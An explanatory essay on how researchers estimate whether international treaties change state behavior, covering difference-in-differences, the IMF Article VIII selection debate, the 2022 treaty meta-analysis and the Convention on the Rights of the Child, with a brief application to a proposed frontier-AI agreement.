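# Do international treaties change what states do? The statistical evidence and its bearing on an AI agreement

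## What does it mean for a treaty to change a state's behavior?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates rights and duties under international law. States use treaties to end wars, cut tariffs, protect refugees and restrict weapons. They have negotiated more than 250,000, according to *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, an analysis that pools the statistical research on treaties. That research, most of it from after 2000, uses data on many countries over many years to test whether joining a treaty changes what a government does. This is hard to establish because a government can keep every promise in a treaty and still do exactly what it would have done without it.

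### From signature to legal force

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) explains that conventions, protocols, charters and covenants can all be treaties if the parties meant to create binding duties. Some "declarations" are not treaties because their drafters chose the word to show that they were only stating aspirations.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, it shows that it is willing to continue the process and takes on a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It accepts the treaty as legally binding only when it ratifies. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, but some states never ratify. The United States, for example, signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but did not ratify it. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed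 a treaty can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

A treaty may have no legal force even after a state ratifies it. Treaties with many parties commonly enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified, and then only for those states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties, was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in 1980. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 2005. States can also attach reservations that exclude particular provisions, so two members of the same treaty may have different duties.

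### Compliance, effect and the underlying problem

Asking whether a treaty "works" can mean asking whether states obeyed it, whether it changed their behavior, or whether the problem it addresses shrank. These questions can have different answers. Compliance is behavior that matches the treaty's rules, whatever the reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what states did under the treaty and what they would have done without it. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala calls the treaty effect "effectiveness," and his *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) provides much of the case for distinguishing it from compliance.

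States can comply with a treaty that barely changes their behavior, and whaling is a clear example. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas changed almost nothing. Compliance appeared nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell along with output, which brought those states within the limits of many environmental treaties.

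The same collapse affected compliance with the Kyoto Protocol, which measured developed countries' targets against their 1990 emissions. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that this baseline let Russia count huge reductions that had nothing to do with its legal commitments. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final figures for 2008–2012 that nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than they had committed to. These nine made up the gap through the Protocol's flexibility mechanisms, such as buying carbon units abroad, so all 36 complied. Together the countries beat their commitment by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, but the paper puts "hot air", meaning surplus allowances that owed nothing to climate policy, at 2.2 billion. The paper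 did not measure what domestic climate policies achieved, so Kyoto may still have had an effect, but full compliance does not establish whether it did.

Such records are to be expected, because governments write the rules that they will later have to follow and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares judging a treaty by its compliance record to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes, which reveal little about the players unless one knows how hard the piece was. The paper measures a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", the distance between what the treaty requires and what states would have done without it. States can comply with a shallow treaty while changing little of what they do.

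A rule can also change the behavior of those who break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet the limit seems to slow them down. Raustiala cites Montana, which for a time replaced its numerical daytime limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent, so the old limit had held a few drivers back even though drivers constantly broke it. Similarly, suppose a treaty requires a 50 percent cut in emissions, and a state whose emissions would otherwise have risen by 10 percent cuts them by 30 percent. The state has plainly violated the treaty, but its emissions are 40 percentage points lower than they would have been.

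Something like this may have happened with acid rain in Europe. Britain suffered little from acid rain, but campaigners there attacked their government using the emission targets in the international agreements as a benchmark, and policy changed. Meyer adds that some governments join a treaty expecting to fall short, because they hope it will pressure them or their successors.

Compliance is still useful as evidence. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, argues that researchers over-corrected when they dropped it, and that dropping it makes it harder to see how law affects behavior. Researchers can often observe compliance directly, but it is not a substitute for the treaty's effect, which they can only estimate.

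A treaty can change its members' behavior without reducing the underlying problem, for example if polluting factories move to countries outside the treaty. A problem can also shrink because of policies the treaty did not cause. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2019) separates the effect of policies on smoking from the effect of the treaty. Many of the measures in the tobacco treaty reduce smoking where governments carry them out, but this does not show that adopting the treaty reduced smoking, because governments might have taken those measures anyway.

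### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the same state in the same year both inside and outside a treaty, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the treaty. Medical researchers do this by assigning patients to treatment at random. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) observe in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* that randomly assigning countries to treaties would not be politically feasible. Researchers therefore have to work with the states that chose to join and those that did not.

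The most common way to estimate a treaty's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares how behavior changed over time in affected states with how it changed in unaffected ones. For example, a study of a pollution treaty might index average emissions per country to 100 in the year before the treaty began.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Non-members | 100 | 90 | −10 |
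| Estimated treaty effect | | | −10 |

Suppose emissions fell from 100 to 80 in countries that joined a treaty, and by 10 in countries that never joined, perhaps because fuel became more expensive or technology improved everywhere. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change gives an estimated treaty effect of −10. The two groups need not start at the same level. If non-members had gone from 150 to 140, comparing final levels would wrongly suggest an effect of −60, but the difference between the two changes would still be −10.

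This calculation assumes that without the treaty, members' emissions would have moved in parallel with those of non-members and fallen to 90. This is called the parallel trends assumption. If members' heavy industry was already closing and their emissions would have fallen to 80 anyway, the true effect is zero, but the calculation still gives −10. The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. In the version where non-members' emissions fall from 150 to 140, the drop is 10 units, or 6.7 percent. If members' emissions would have fallen by the same percentage, they would have reached 93.3 without the treaty, and the effect is −13.3.

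Researchers can test the assumption only in part. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) describes the usual check, which is to see whether the two groups moved together before the treaty. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove that they would have kept moving together without the treaty. This is a particular concern because states choose whether to join.

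*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) lists two further conditions that tend to get less attention, the absence of anticipation and the absence of spillovers. Anticipation occurs when, for example, a government cleans up its industry between signing and ratifying. A study that dates membership from ratification will count that improvement as happening before membership and miss part of the effect. Spillovers are hard to rule out because states trade with each other. Suppose factories moved from members to non-members because of the treaty, and non-members' emissions would otherwise have fallen to 85. Then members would also have reached 85 without the treaty, if trends were parallel, and the real effect on them is −5.

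### From two groups to many countries

A large-n study extends this comparison to many countries, pairs of countries or years. Each row of its data describes one unit of observation. In research on human rights or pollution, the unit is often a country in a given year, so 150 countries followed for 30 years give 4,500 rows. In research on trade, it is often a pair of countries in a given year. Each row records whether the treaty applied and the outcome the treaty might have changed. The outcome may be a policy, such as a new tax, or a later result, such as carbon emissions or people's health. A treaty may well change the policy without visibly changing emissions.

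The researcher then fits an equation of roughly this form:

outcome = country effect + year effect + *b* × membership + control variables + error

Membership equals 1 if the country belongs to the treaty in that year and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the estimated treaty effect. Control variables are other measured influences on the outcome, such as income or population, which the researcher tries to hold constant. Controlling for environmental laws that members passed because of the treaty, however, will remove part of the treaty's effect from the estimate.

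The country effect and year effect are known as fixed effects. A country fixed effect gives each country its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same over the period, such as its geography, even if nobody has measured it. A year fixed effect removes the influence of anything that affected all countries equally in a given year, such as a worldwide recession. The remaining variation is each country's change relative to the change common to all countries. With two groups and two periods, the equation gives exactly the −10 in the table. Fixed effects cannot remove influences that vary both by country and over time. If a new government ratifies a torture treaty and separately reforms the police, any fall in torture caused by the reforms will look like an effect of the treaty.

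This method also has a technical fault that researchers understood only recently. States join treaties at different dates, and the equation uses early joiners as part of the comparison group for late ones, even though the treaty may still be changing the early joiners' behavior. Baker and his co-authors warn that when effects vary, the estimates can be too large, too small or even of the wrong sign. Newer methods avoid those comparisons, but much of the treaty literature predates them.

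### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

Estimates from noisy data are uncertain, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The usual choice is a 95 percent interval. If a study were repeated 100 times and its assumptions held, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. When the interval excludes zero, researchers call the estimate statistically significant.

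The estimate of −10 is statistically significant if its interval runs from −16 to −4, but not if it runs from −22 to +2. In the second case, a fall of 20 fits the data exactly as well as no change, since both are 10 away from the estimate, so the result doesn't show that the treaty had no effect. To support the claim that a treaty does little or nothing, a study needs a narrow interval around zero, say from −1 to +1.

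Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. If the true effect is −10, a study precise enough to produce the narrower of the first two intervals would find a significant result about 90 percent of the time. A study with the precision of the wider interval would find one only a little over a third of the time. Treaty studies are prone to low power because there are only about 200 states, some treaties have so many members that few non-members are left for comparison, and 30 yearly records of one country provide much less information than records of 30 different countries.

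Headlines tend to blur the difference between treaties that have failed and treaties whose benefits have not been demonstrated. One example is *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by the Canadian research group Global Strategy Lab. Its text says, more cautiously, that numerous treaties in fields such as the environment and security have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to demonstrate a benefit. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to negotiate another treaty.

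The difference between complying with a treaty and changing behavior because of it matters in the debate over an international agreement to restrain frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that exist or are under development. Supporters expect governments to hold developers back more with an agreement than without one. Skeptics expect governments to carry on regardless, or think any restraint would have come anyway. Both are claims about a treaty's effect, and a long list of treaties that states have obeyed supports neither. States could comply perfectly with an agreement that banned only systems nobody planned to build, without changing what they do. An agreement that several governments partly broke might still slow development a good deal, though whether a partial slowdown would make anyone safer depends on the nature of the danger.

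## How can a treaty's effect be told apart from the kind of state that joins?

Imagine 100 states, 40 of which intend to behave well whatever happens. All 40 join a treaty, along with 10 others. If the treaty does nothing, 40 of the 50 members (80 percent) behave well, and none of the 50 non-members do. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 80 percentage points, even though the treaty had no effect. This is a selection effect, a false or distorted treaty effect that arises because states that join differ from states that do not. Downs and colleagues argue that one source of it is that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

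Difference-in-differences solves the problem if the 40 states had already behaved well for years, because their behavior would not have changed when they joined. It fails if they decided to behave well at about the time they joined, because the calculation would then count the whole 80-point improvement as the treaty's effect.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares treaty research to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, even a drug that works may seem to make people ill. Similarly, a human rights treaty that reduces repression could seem to increase it if repressive governments are the ones that ratify it. Comparisons between treaties have the same weakness, because governments choose a treaty's terms as well as whether to join.

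### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have argued about selection most directly over Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. For example, if a firm owes money to a foreign supplier, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. New IMF members can keep their existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no time limit, so each government decides whether and when to commit. The commitment is permanent, but the IMF offers no direct reward for making it and rarely punishes governments that break it.

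*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) uses data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly records, compared with 76 percent for other countries. To estimate how much of this gap the commitment caused, the paper uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It controls for factors including economic growth, the balance of payments, the use of IMF loans and the time since a country last restricted payments. With these factors held constant, a country's estimated chance of restricting payments was 87 percent without the commitment and 69 percent with it, a difference of 18 points. The estimated effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had practically disappeared after six years.

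Simmons attributed this to reputation. Investors and traders expect a government to keep a legal promise, so breaking it harms the government, especially one that has only recently lifted restrictions and wants to regain their trust. The estimate is sound only if the control variables capture everything that affects both the decision to commit and later policy. A government's determination to open its economy probably affects both, and nobody can measure it directly.

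Von Stein reanalyzed the same data and found that much of the change came before the commitment. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. During those years their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This fits how the IMF works, since its staff first encourage a government to remove restrictions and usually urge it to accept Article VIII only afterwards. On this view the treaty mostly separates governments already disposed to comply from the rest (screening), and does less to make members behave better than they otherwise would (constraining).

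To separate the two, von Stein used a selection model, which estimates the decision to join together with the behavior that follows. It had three equations, which in simplified form are:

tendency to sign = measured influences + *u*

signatory's tendency to restrict = measured influences + *e*₁

non-signatory's tendency to restrict = measured influences + *e*₂

Here *u*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for all unmeasured influences. If *u* is unrelated to the other two, unmeasured selection does not bias an ordinary comparison. If the correlations are negative, the unmeasured influences that lead states to sign also lead them to restrict less, so an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect. If they are positive, it understates the effect. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second was not statistically significant. After correcting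 for this selection, Von Stein found that the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

A selection model can therefore allow for influences that nobody has measured, but only by assuming how they are distributed. Von Stein's model assumed that they follow a joint bell curve, which nobody can check directly. Selection models also work best with a variable that affects joining but has no separate effect on behavior. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that von Stein had not justified any such variable. They also objected that the model included a marker for the years after signing. Because that marker identifies signatories perfectly, a selection model that includes it cannot produce reliable estimates.

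In their most telling check, they ran von Stein's model without the correction for selection. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimate was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it, so the correction accounted for only a small part of the drop from Simmons's 27 points. Most of the rest came from other modeling choices, particularly how each analysis allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. This weakens von Stein's case that selection explained the original result, but also shows that the 27-point figure depended heavily on a technical choice.

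### What matching recovered

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each state that joined with a similar state that did not. They divided the records into six-year windows and found 66 in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year, along with 1,634 potential comparison windows. For each window they calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability of joining given a country's measured characteristics. The average was 0.43 for the countries that joined but only 0.02 for the others, so most of the non-joiners were too different to be useful comparisons.

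They then paired joiners with non-joiners that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar propensity scores. To capture some of a government's political will, they also accounted for how open it was to foreign capital, whether it belonged to the world trade system and how democratic it was. Depending on how they filled gaps in the data, they found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 joiners. Accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and by 24.2 points in the year after.

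These estimates are close to the original ones, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the signing year runs from −0.7 to 35.6 points, which includes zero. The interval for the following year, from 3.9 to 43.1, excludes zero but includes von Stein's figure of 13. The matched countries were also unusual, because most had not yet changed policy. In the matched sample that Simmons and Hopkins describe, the share of joiners restricting payments fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent in the four years before signing. The result may not apply to the many governments that had already lifted their restrictions.

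Matching makes results depend less on a particular equation, because it compares states that are already alike in the ways researchers have measured. It cannot remove differences they have not measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, and such differences seem to be common. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) used 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor "affected" outcomes that had little or nothing to do with it. They found a statistically significant effect on 34 percent of these outcomes, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold.

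### Why a treaty can screen and constrain at once

Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, although Von Stein's title presents these as alternatives. If breaking a promise carries a penalty, governments that expect to break it will tend to stay out, and the same penalty can restrain those that join. In the example of the 100 states, suppose the 40 well-meaning governments all intend to comply when they join, but a financial crisis later tempts them to reimpose restrictions. If 12 would do so without the treaty and only four do so with it, the treaty has changed the behavior of eight states.

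A change of government is a good test, because the new leaders did not choose the commitment and may not share the aims behind it. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) used matching to study shifts from right to left in control of the executive in countries that had accepted Article VIII. These shifts weakened the treaty's effect but did not eliminate it. That is hard to explain if the only governments that join are those that would have complied anyway, though matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

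### Instrumental variables and synthetic controls

An instrumental variable is something that makes states more or less likely to join a treaty but affects their behavior in no other way. For example, a lottery might give some governments free legal help with ratification. If the winners were 30 percentage points more likely to join and 6 percentage points more likely to behave well, joining must have caused the 6-point difference. Dividing 6 by 30 gives an effect of 20 percentage points for the states that joined only because of the help. Unmeasured differences such as political will don't bias this estimate, because the lottery is unrelated to them. But the method gives no estimate for states that would have joined anyway.

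Good instruments are rare in treaty research, and weak ones can badly distort estimates. If the lottery had made states only 3 points more likely to join, a chance difference of 1 point in their behavior would look like a treaty effect of 33 points. In 2000, Simmons decided against using an instrument, partly because of this danger and partly because there was no obvious way to construct one.

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018), Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues re-examined Article VIII with a selection model that did not require the hidden influences to follow a joint bell curve. They tried many possible shapes and kept the one that best fitted the data. In their results, the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points for countries that had signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that had not. They read the difference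 as evidence of screening, because the states that would have had to change most stayed out. They also found that the commitment constrained signatories for about ten years after signing, though less than Simmons had estimated.

Their model still needed something like an instrument. It assumed that the share of countries that had accepted Article VIII, both worldwide and in a government's region, affected that government's restrictions only by making it more likely to accept Article VIII too. This assumption is doubtful for the regional share, because Simmons had found that governments restricted payments more when their neighbors did. A government whose neighbors had accepted Article VIII might lift its restrictions to compete for trade and investment without accepting it. The evidence that Article VIII constrains governments to some degree is fairly good, since several methods have found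 an effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimates from 2005 onward range from about 6 to 24 points, and they cover different groups of countries at different times.

Synthetic controls are suited to estimating a treaty's effect on one country or a handful. The researcher compares the member with a weighted average of several non-members, choosing weights that make the average follow the member's record before the treaty. For example, a mix of 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another might track a member's emissions closely for 20 years. If the member's emissions fall to 80 after the treaty and the mix's fall to 90, the estimated effect is −10. A long, close match before the treaty suggests that the mix also resembles the member in ways that nobody has measured. But like fixed effects, the method cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of other changes a new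 government makes in the same year. It may also be impossible to match a country with very unusual behavior using any combination of others.

### Anticipation, spillovers and missing comparison groups

Restrictions fell before countries accepted Article VIII. Governments may have signed because they had already opened up, or they may have opened up because they planned to sign. In the second case the early change is part of the treaty's effect, and Simmons and Hopkins point out that counting it would make the effect larger than they estimated. Von Stein thought it unlikely that governments had opened up because they planned to sign. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be odd if governments had lifted them to build a reputation. Future signatories also restricted less than countries that never signed, even long before signing.

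Neither argument settles the matter, and changing the statistical method won't either. Researchers who start measuring before a government signs will capture what it did to prepare, but they may also credit the treaty with the changes that led the government to join. Records of why a government changed its policy can help more than another statistical method.

Spillovers can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making a treaty look less effective than it is. If Article VIII led members to lift restrictions and neighboring non-members did the same in order to compete, the gap between the groups would shrink. In the example of the 100 states, if the treaty led 10 more of the 50 non-members to behave well, the gap would fall from 80 points to 60, even though the treaty had now done some good. Researchers can compare members only with non-members that have little contact with them,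 but those countries are likely to differ from members in other ways.

Near-universal membership can leave no useful comparison group. If 190 of 195 states join a treaty, the other five are unlikely to show how the 190 would have behaved without it. Matching will yield few pairs, and a synthetic control will have almost no states to average. A selection model will still produce an estimate, but it will depend almost entirely on the model's assumptions. Researchers can compare early joiners with states that had not yet joined, but only until the last large group joins, so this comparison cannot measure long-term effects. Withdrawals sometimes create a new comparison, as India's termination of many investment treaties did, but governments also choose whether to leave, and the policies of those that do may already have been changing.

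## What do the studies show when they are pooled?

Even for Article VIII, a single promise in one agreement, estimates range from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Someone could find a study to support almost any answer to whether treaties in general change behavior. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many studies. It leaves less room for picking only the studies that support a preferred answer, because it includes every study that meets rules set in advance.

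The first meta-analysis to cover treaties of all kinds was *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. Steven Hoffman, a legal scholar at the Global Strategy Lab, led the ten-year project. The team collected 224 quantitative studies and pooled the 82 with the stronger methods.

In 2015, Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen summarized 90 evaluations of treaties in words, without pooling their numbers. According to the research plan that Hoffman and colleagues published for the larger project in 2016, the review found mixed effects that depended on the treaty, the outcome and the circumstances, but it had not searched the literature systematically. Under the plan, the studies from that review went straight to the second stage of screening, so the 2022 analysis extends the earlier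 review and is not an independent check on it. *The effects of international human rights treaties on the population's health* (Nichele and Ferreira, 2025) also sets out to describe the literature on whether ratification is associated with better health.

### Putting torture and tariffs on one scale

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find its 224 studies, as Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. The research plan required each study to measure how an international law affected some outcome across countries, and it required two reviewers to screen each title and abstract independently. The plan covered health and the conditions that affect it, which it defined broadly enough to include trade, armed conflict and poverty. An outcome could be life expectancy, carbon emissions, the supply of a medicine or a new tax.

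These outcomes have no common unit, so the plan was to convert each result to a standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcome varies. If members of a treaty emit 10 units less than non-members and the standard deviation is 50, the standardized difference is 0.2, which is a small effect by the plan's rule of thumb.

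According to the Global Strategy Lab, the team ended up using a different measure, the Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). In the pollution example from the first section, the estimated effect was −10. If the 95 percent interval runs from −16 to −4, the standard error is about 3 and the Z-statistic is about 3.3 in the direction the treaty intended. If the interval runs from −22 to +2, the standard error is about 6 and the Z-statistic is about 1.6. A Z-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Most studies that use regression report an estimate and its standard error, so the Z-statistic is easy to calculate for outcomes as different as torture and tariffs.

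To pool the results, the team planned to average them with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. When results differ by more than chance would explain, the model widens the interval around their average. This is a sensible choice because there is little reason to expect a fisheries agreement and a torture convention to have the same effect. The team also used meta-regression, in which each row of data is a study's result and the explanatory variables are features of the study or the treaty.

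### Trade and finance against everything else

The 82 pooled studies covered 53 treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 20 of them dealt with trade and finance and five with the environment. The other 28 dealt with human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Hoffman's team calculated a separate average for each of the six fields and found a measurable effect in the intended direction only for trade and finance.

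The treaties with the best results were the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the agreements behind the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the Treaty of Asunción, which created the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Four human rights treaties were among those with negative results: the American and European conventions on human rights, the United Nations covenant on economic and social rights, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Of the treaty terms compared, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results outside trade and finance.

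Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the paper, began his answer to that question in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* with "Not really." York University announced the finding in *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), with a headline saying "they mostly don't."

The positive result for trade should be examined as closely as the negative results elsewhere. Among the studies of social outcomes and civil liberties, two of the largest beneficial effects were for the GATT, which the Global Strategy Lab reports was associated with less child labor and easier migration to new member countries. The GATT covers tariffs and other trade barriers. It may have reduced child labor indirectly by making families richer, or countries may have joined while they were already growing and reforming. Chaudoin and his co-authors found that membership of the GATT or its successor seemed to affect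 about a third of the outcomes they had chosen for having little or nothing to do with it. Pooling does not remove a bias that many studies share, and averaging many similarly biased estimates can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

### What an average Z-statistic leaves out

A Z-statistic measures how strongly a study's data count against an effect of zero, not how large the effect is.

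| | Estimated improvement | Standard error | Z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty A, many observations | 1% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Treaty B, few observations | 20% | 12 | 1.7 |

Treaty B's estimated effect is 20 times as large as treaty A's, but its Z-statistic is less than half as large. Judged by Z-statistics, treaty A looks more successful, even though its 1 percent improvement might not justify the effort of negotiating it. A government therefore can't use the pooled results to estimate how much trade rises or how much pollution falls when it joins a treaty.

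This may help explain why trade stands out. Studies of human rights usually have one row of data per country and year, while studies of trade often have one row per pair of countries and year. A sample of 150 countries therefore gives 150 rows a year in a human rights study and 11,175 in a trade study. If all those rows were independent, an effect of the same size relative to the noise would produce a Z-statistic more than eight times as large in the trade study. The rows are far from independent, because everything that happens to France affects all 149 of its pairs, and careful researchers allow for this. Even so, the extra rows probably still give trade studies somewhat larger Z-statistics.

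The choice of scale also affects how much each study counts. Meta-analyses normally give more weight to more precise studies, and that was the research plan. But dividing every estimate by its own standard error gives all the results a standard error of about 1. Weighting them by precision then makes little difference, so a study of 30 countries counts about as much as a study of 150.

The average also mixes what a treaty demands with what might eventually follow from it, because the research plan treated all outcomes as equally important. An environmental treaty that requires a tax can look effective if researchers check whether governments passed the tax, and ineffective if they measure air quality a few years later. If researchers tend to judge trade agreements by trade and human rights treaties by distant outcomes such as life expectancy, the human rights treaties face a harder test.

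An average near zero can also come from treaties that have opposite effects. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Reinbold 2019) reviews earlier research on human rights and finds that results varied by treaty. Studies generally reported benefits from the convention on discrimination against women, harm from the Convention against Torture, and no effect from the covenant on civil and political rights. If the Z-statistics for these treaties were +2, −2 and 0, the average would be zero, which would describe only the covenant. The reported effects may not be real, but "human rights treaties have no effect" would be a poor summary of these findings.

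### The treaties that nobody counted

The 53 treaties are about one in every 5,000 of the more than 250,000 that exist. Many of the rest are minor agreements that nobody would think of evaluating, so the small fraction matters less than how the 53 came to be in the sample.

The analysis covered only treaties with more than two parties. It therefore excludes the bilateral nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are some of the best-known security treaties of the last century. It also excludes the thousands of two-country investment treaties, which researchers have studied heavily. The security result applies only to multilateral treaties and is based on only a few of them, since the 28 treaties outside trade, finance and the environment covered four fields, an average of seven each.

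A treaty could also be included only if a researcher had studied it with usable data. This favors treaties on subjects that governments measure every year, and treaties with enough non-members for comparison. It works against treaties meant to prevent rare events, such as nuclear war, because there is no meaningful yearly count for a treaty to reduce. The search may also have missed some relevant studies. The version for the medical database MEDLINE required a word such as "treaty" or "agreement" to appear within three words of a term such as "international", "global" or "multilateral". It could have missed a paper whose summary named only the GATT or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

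It is hard to say which way all this pushes the result. Researchers may prefer famous treaties, which tend to be ambitious and widely ratified, but treaties often need weak terms to be widely ratified. Journals have also usually been more willing to publish significant findings than null ones. If most of the significant findings were favorable, this publication bias would make treaties look more effective than they are, and the weak averages outside trade would be even more striking. But a finding that a human rights treaty made abuse worse is at least as publishable as a finding that it helped, so in that field the bias could exaggerate results in both directions.

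### A failed treaty or an unproven one?

The average effects outside trade and finance may be insignificant as much because the studies had low statistical power as because the treaties had little effect. Low power is normal in this kind of research. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues collected 16,649 statistical tests from 351 meta-analyses in political science. They treated the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect and calculated how likely each test was to detect it. The median test had a power of about 10 percent, so it would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. Only about one test in ten reached 80 percent, the level that researchers usually aim for.

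If treaty studies are similar, we would expect many insignificant results even if many treaties had modest effects. Counting the studies that found a significant benefit would then be a bad way to judge treaties.

Pooling helps when individual studies have low power. A study with 10 percent power has, on average, a Z-statistic of about 0.65, well short of significance. But ten such studies, if they were independent and estimated the same effect, would together have a 54 percent chance of detecting it, and 20 would have an 83 percent chance. So finding no measurable average effect across studies outside trade and finance is more informative than finding none in a single study. How much more depends on how many independent estimates each field contains. Studies of human rights treaties mostly draw on the same countries and years, and often on the same few indexes of abuse, so 20 of them provide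 much less information than 20 separate experiments. Disagreement between studies further widens the interval around the pooled estimate.

Chilton and Posner warn that features of human rights data can also lead researchers to conclude mistakenly that treaties have improved human rights. Ratifications accumulate over the decades, so they will correlate with anything else that has risen over the same period. A country's record in one year also closely resembles its record the year before, so a study that treats the two as separate evidence will report a standard error that is too small, and therefore a Z-statistic that is too large.

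The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Outside trade and finance, researchers have not shown that multilateral treaties produce their intended effects on average. The evidence counts against large benefits across most treaties in a field, because even mediocre studies should have detected them. It does not rule out modest benefits, or large ones from particular treaties. The Global Strategy Lab's policy brief goes further, advising that treaties outside trade and finance without enforcement mechanisms are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort." An average Z-statistic cannot establish this, because it measures neither the size of a treaty's benefits nor the effort the treaty takes.

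### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, one of the most widely ratified treaties ever written, had the most harmful results in the analysis. It was associated with more child labor and with worse human rights practices, including lower ratings based on Amnesty International's reports. It was not associated with better health. The Global Strategy Lab suggests that repressive governments may have signed human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they would face little penalty for breaking them.

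That would explain why a treaty failed to help. It explains less well why things would get worse, unless governments used the praise for signing as cover for more abuse. It also fits the convention poorly. All 193 members of the United Nations except the United States are parties to it, so membership hardly separates repressive governments from the rest.

Countries did differ in when they joined. About a third became bound by the convention in 1990, another third in the next two years and the rest later. Reinbold compared the developing countries that joined in 1990 with those that waited until at least 1993, and the two groups already differed before the convention existed. In the late 1980s, the early joiners averaged 128 deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, against 86 among the late joiners. About 51 percent of infants in the early joiners had received three doses of the vaccine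 against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, against 69 percent in the late joiners. A study that compared members with non-members in the early 1990s without fully allowing for these differences would have found that children were worse off under the convention. Von Stein's drug trial has the same problem, because the people who took the medicine were the sick ones.

Reinbold tried to solve it with synthetic controls, matching each of 43 early joiners to a weighted mix of 21 late ones. Over the first three years, vaccination rates rose by about 4 to 5 percent more in the countries that had joined. Child mortality also fell further in those countries, by one or two deaths per 1,000 births, but this difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary regression gave smaller estimates for vaccination, from 1.0 to 2.3 percent, none of which was significant.

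This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but it does not prove that the convention raised vaccination rates. The matching used each country's average over 1985–1989, so it could miss differences in how fast rates were already rising. The United Nations Children's Fund had begun a worldwide immunization campaign in 1985, which may have made its quickest gains in countries where few children had been vaccinated, and many of those countries joined early. Governments that ratified quickly may also have already been working to vaccinate more children.

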